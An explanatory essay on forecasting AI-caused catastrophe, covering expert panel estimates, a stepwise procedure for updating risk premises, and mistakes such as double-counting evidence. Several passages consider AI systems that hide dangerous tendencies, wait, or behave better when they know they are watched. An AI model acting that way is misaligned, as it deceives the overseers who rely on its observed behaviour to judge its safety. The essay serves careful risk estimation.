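The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the ninth round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked how likely a catastrophe is to kill more than 10 percent of the world's population, both from any source and directly from AI. The experts gave the AI-related catastrophe a 0.3 percent chance by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, according to the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

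These figures don't show a fall from the 20 percent of 2023, because the panel has different members and uses an earlier end date and a different definition of catastrophe. The new definition excludes a loss of power without deaths. Definitions can change the answer a great deal. In *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT survey of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

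The panel could eventually show how evidence about planning affects people's estimates of risk. In the eighth round, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists forecast METR's time horizon and the arrival of human-level AI. If the same people answer these questions and questions about risk over several years, researchers can check whether those who start predicting earlier dates also raise their estimates of risk.

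The Institute has also started a public dashboard of AI models' forecasts of catastrophic risks. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Revising a risk estimate based on evidence about planning depends on conditional forecasts.

### A short procedure

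1. Write down the outcome and the date. "Almost everyone permanently loses power by 2070" and "AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050" need separate estimates.
2. Before looking at the new evidence, give each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.
3. Revise feasibility using the timeline forecast, and leave the conditional risk alone for the moment.
4. For each later premise, estimate how likely the evidence would be if the premise were true and if it were false. Allow for systems that would hide or wait.
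5. Multiply the premises, then add the other routes to catastrophe.
6. Repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest values that seem reasonable, and report the range.

The range matters because much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be from one in six to four in six, and someone who had to act on a single number would not know that.

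### Usual mistakes

The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose five models from one developer all behave well for a year. With w at 50 percent, treating this as five independent results would cut the estimate of overall risk from 7.9 to 1.3 percent. If the models share training and monitoring, the five results may provide little more evidence than one, which would leave the estimate near 5.8 percent.

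Expert opinion can cause the same error. In the 2023 study, the most informative event for each group was a change of mind by people it already trusted. Readers count a METR result twice if they revise an estimate because of it and then revise again because a respected researcher has responded to it.

Good behaviour is evidence of danger only if dangerous systems are more likely to behave well than safe ones. Some people nonetheless treat every result as bad news, reasoning that an agent that misbehaves is dangerous and one that behaves well must be hiding something. If agents can hide dangerous tendencies, a year without misbehaviour may be no evidence of safety. But the estimate of risk should go up only if there is some further sign of deception, such as an agent that behaves better when it knows it is being watched.

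A shorter timeline can also be counted more than once. It raises the estimate for feasibility by a given date, and it may raise the estimates for difficulty and disempowerment because people have less time to prepare. Each of those changes needs its own reason. Doubling the final estimate as well, because progress is fast, would count the same speed again.
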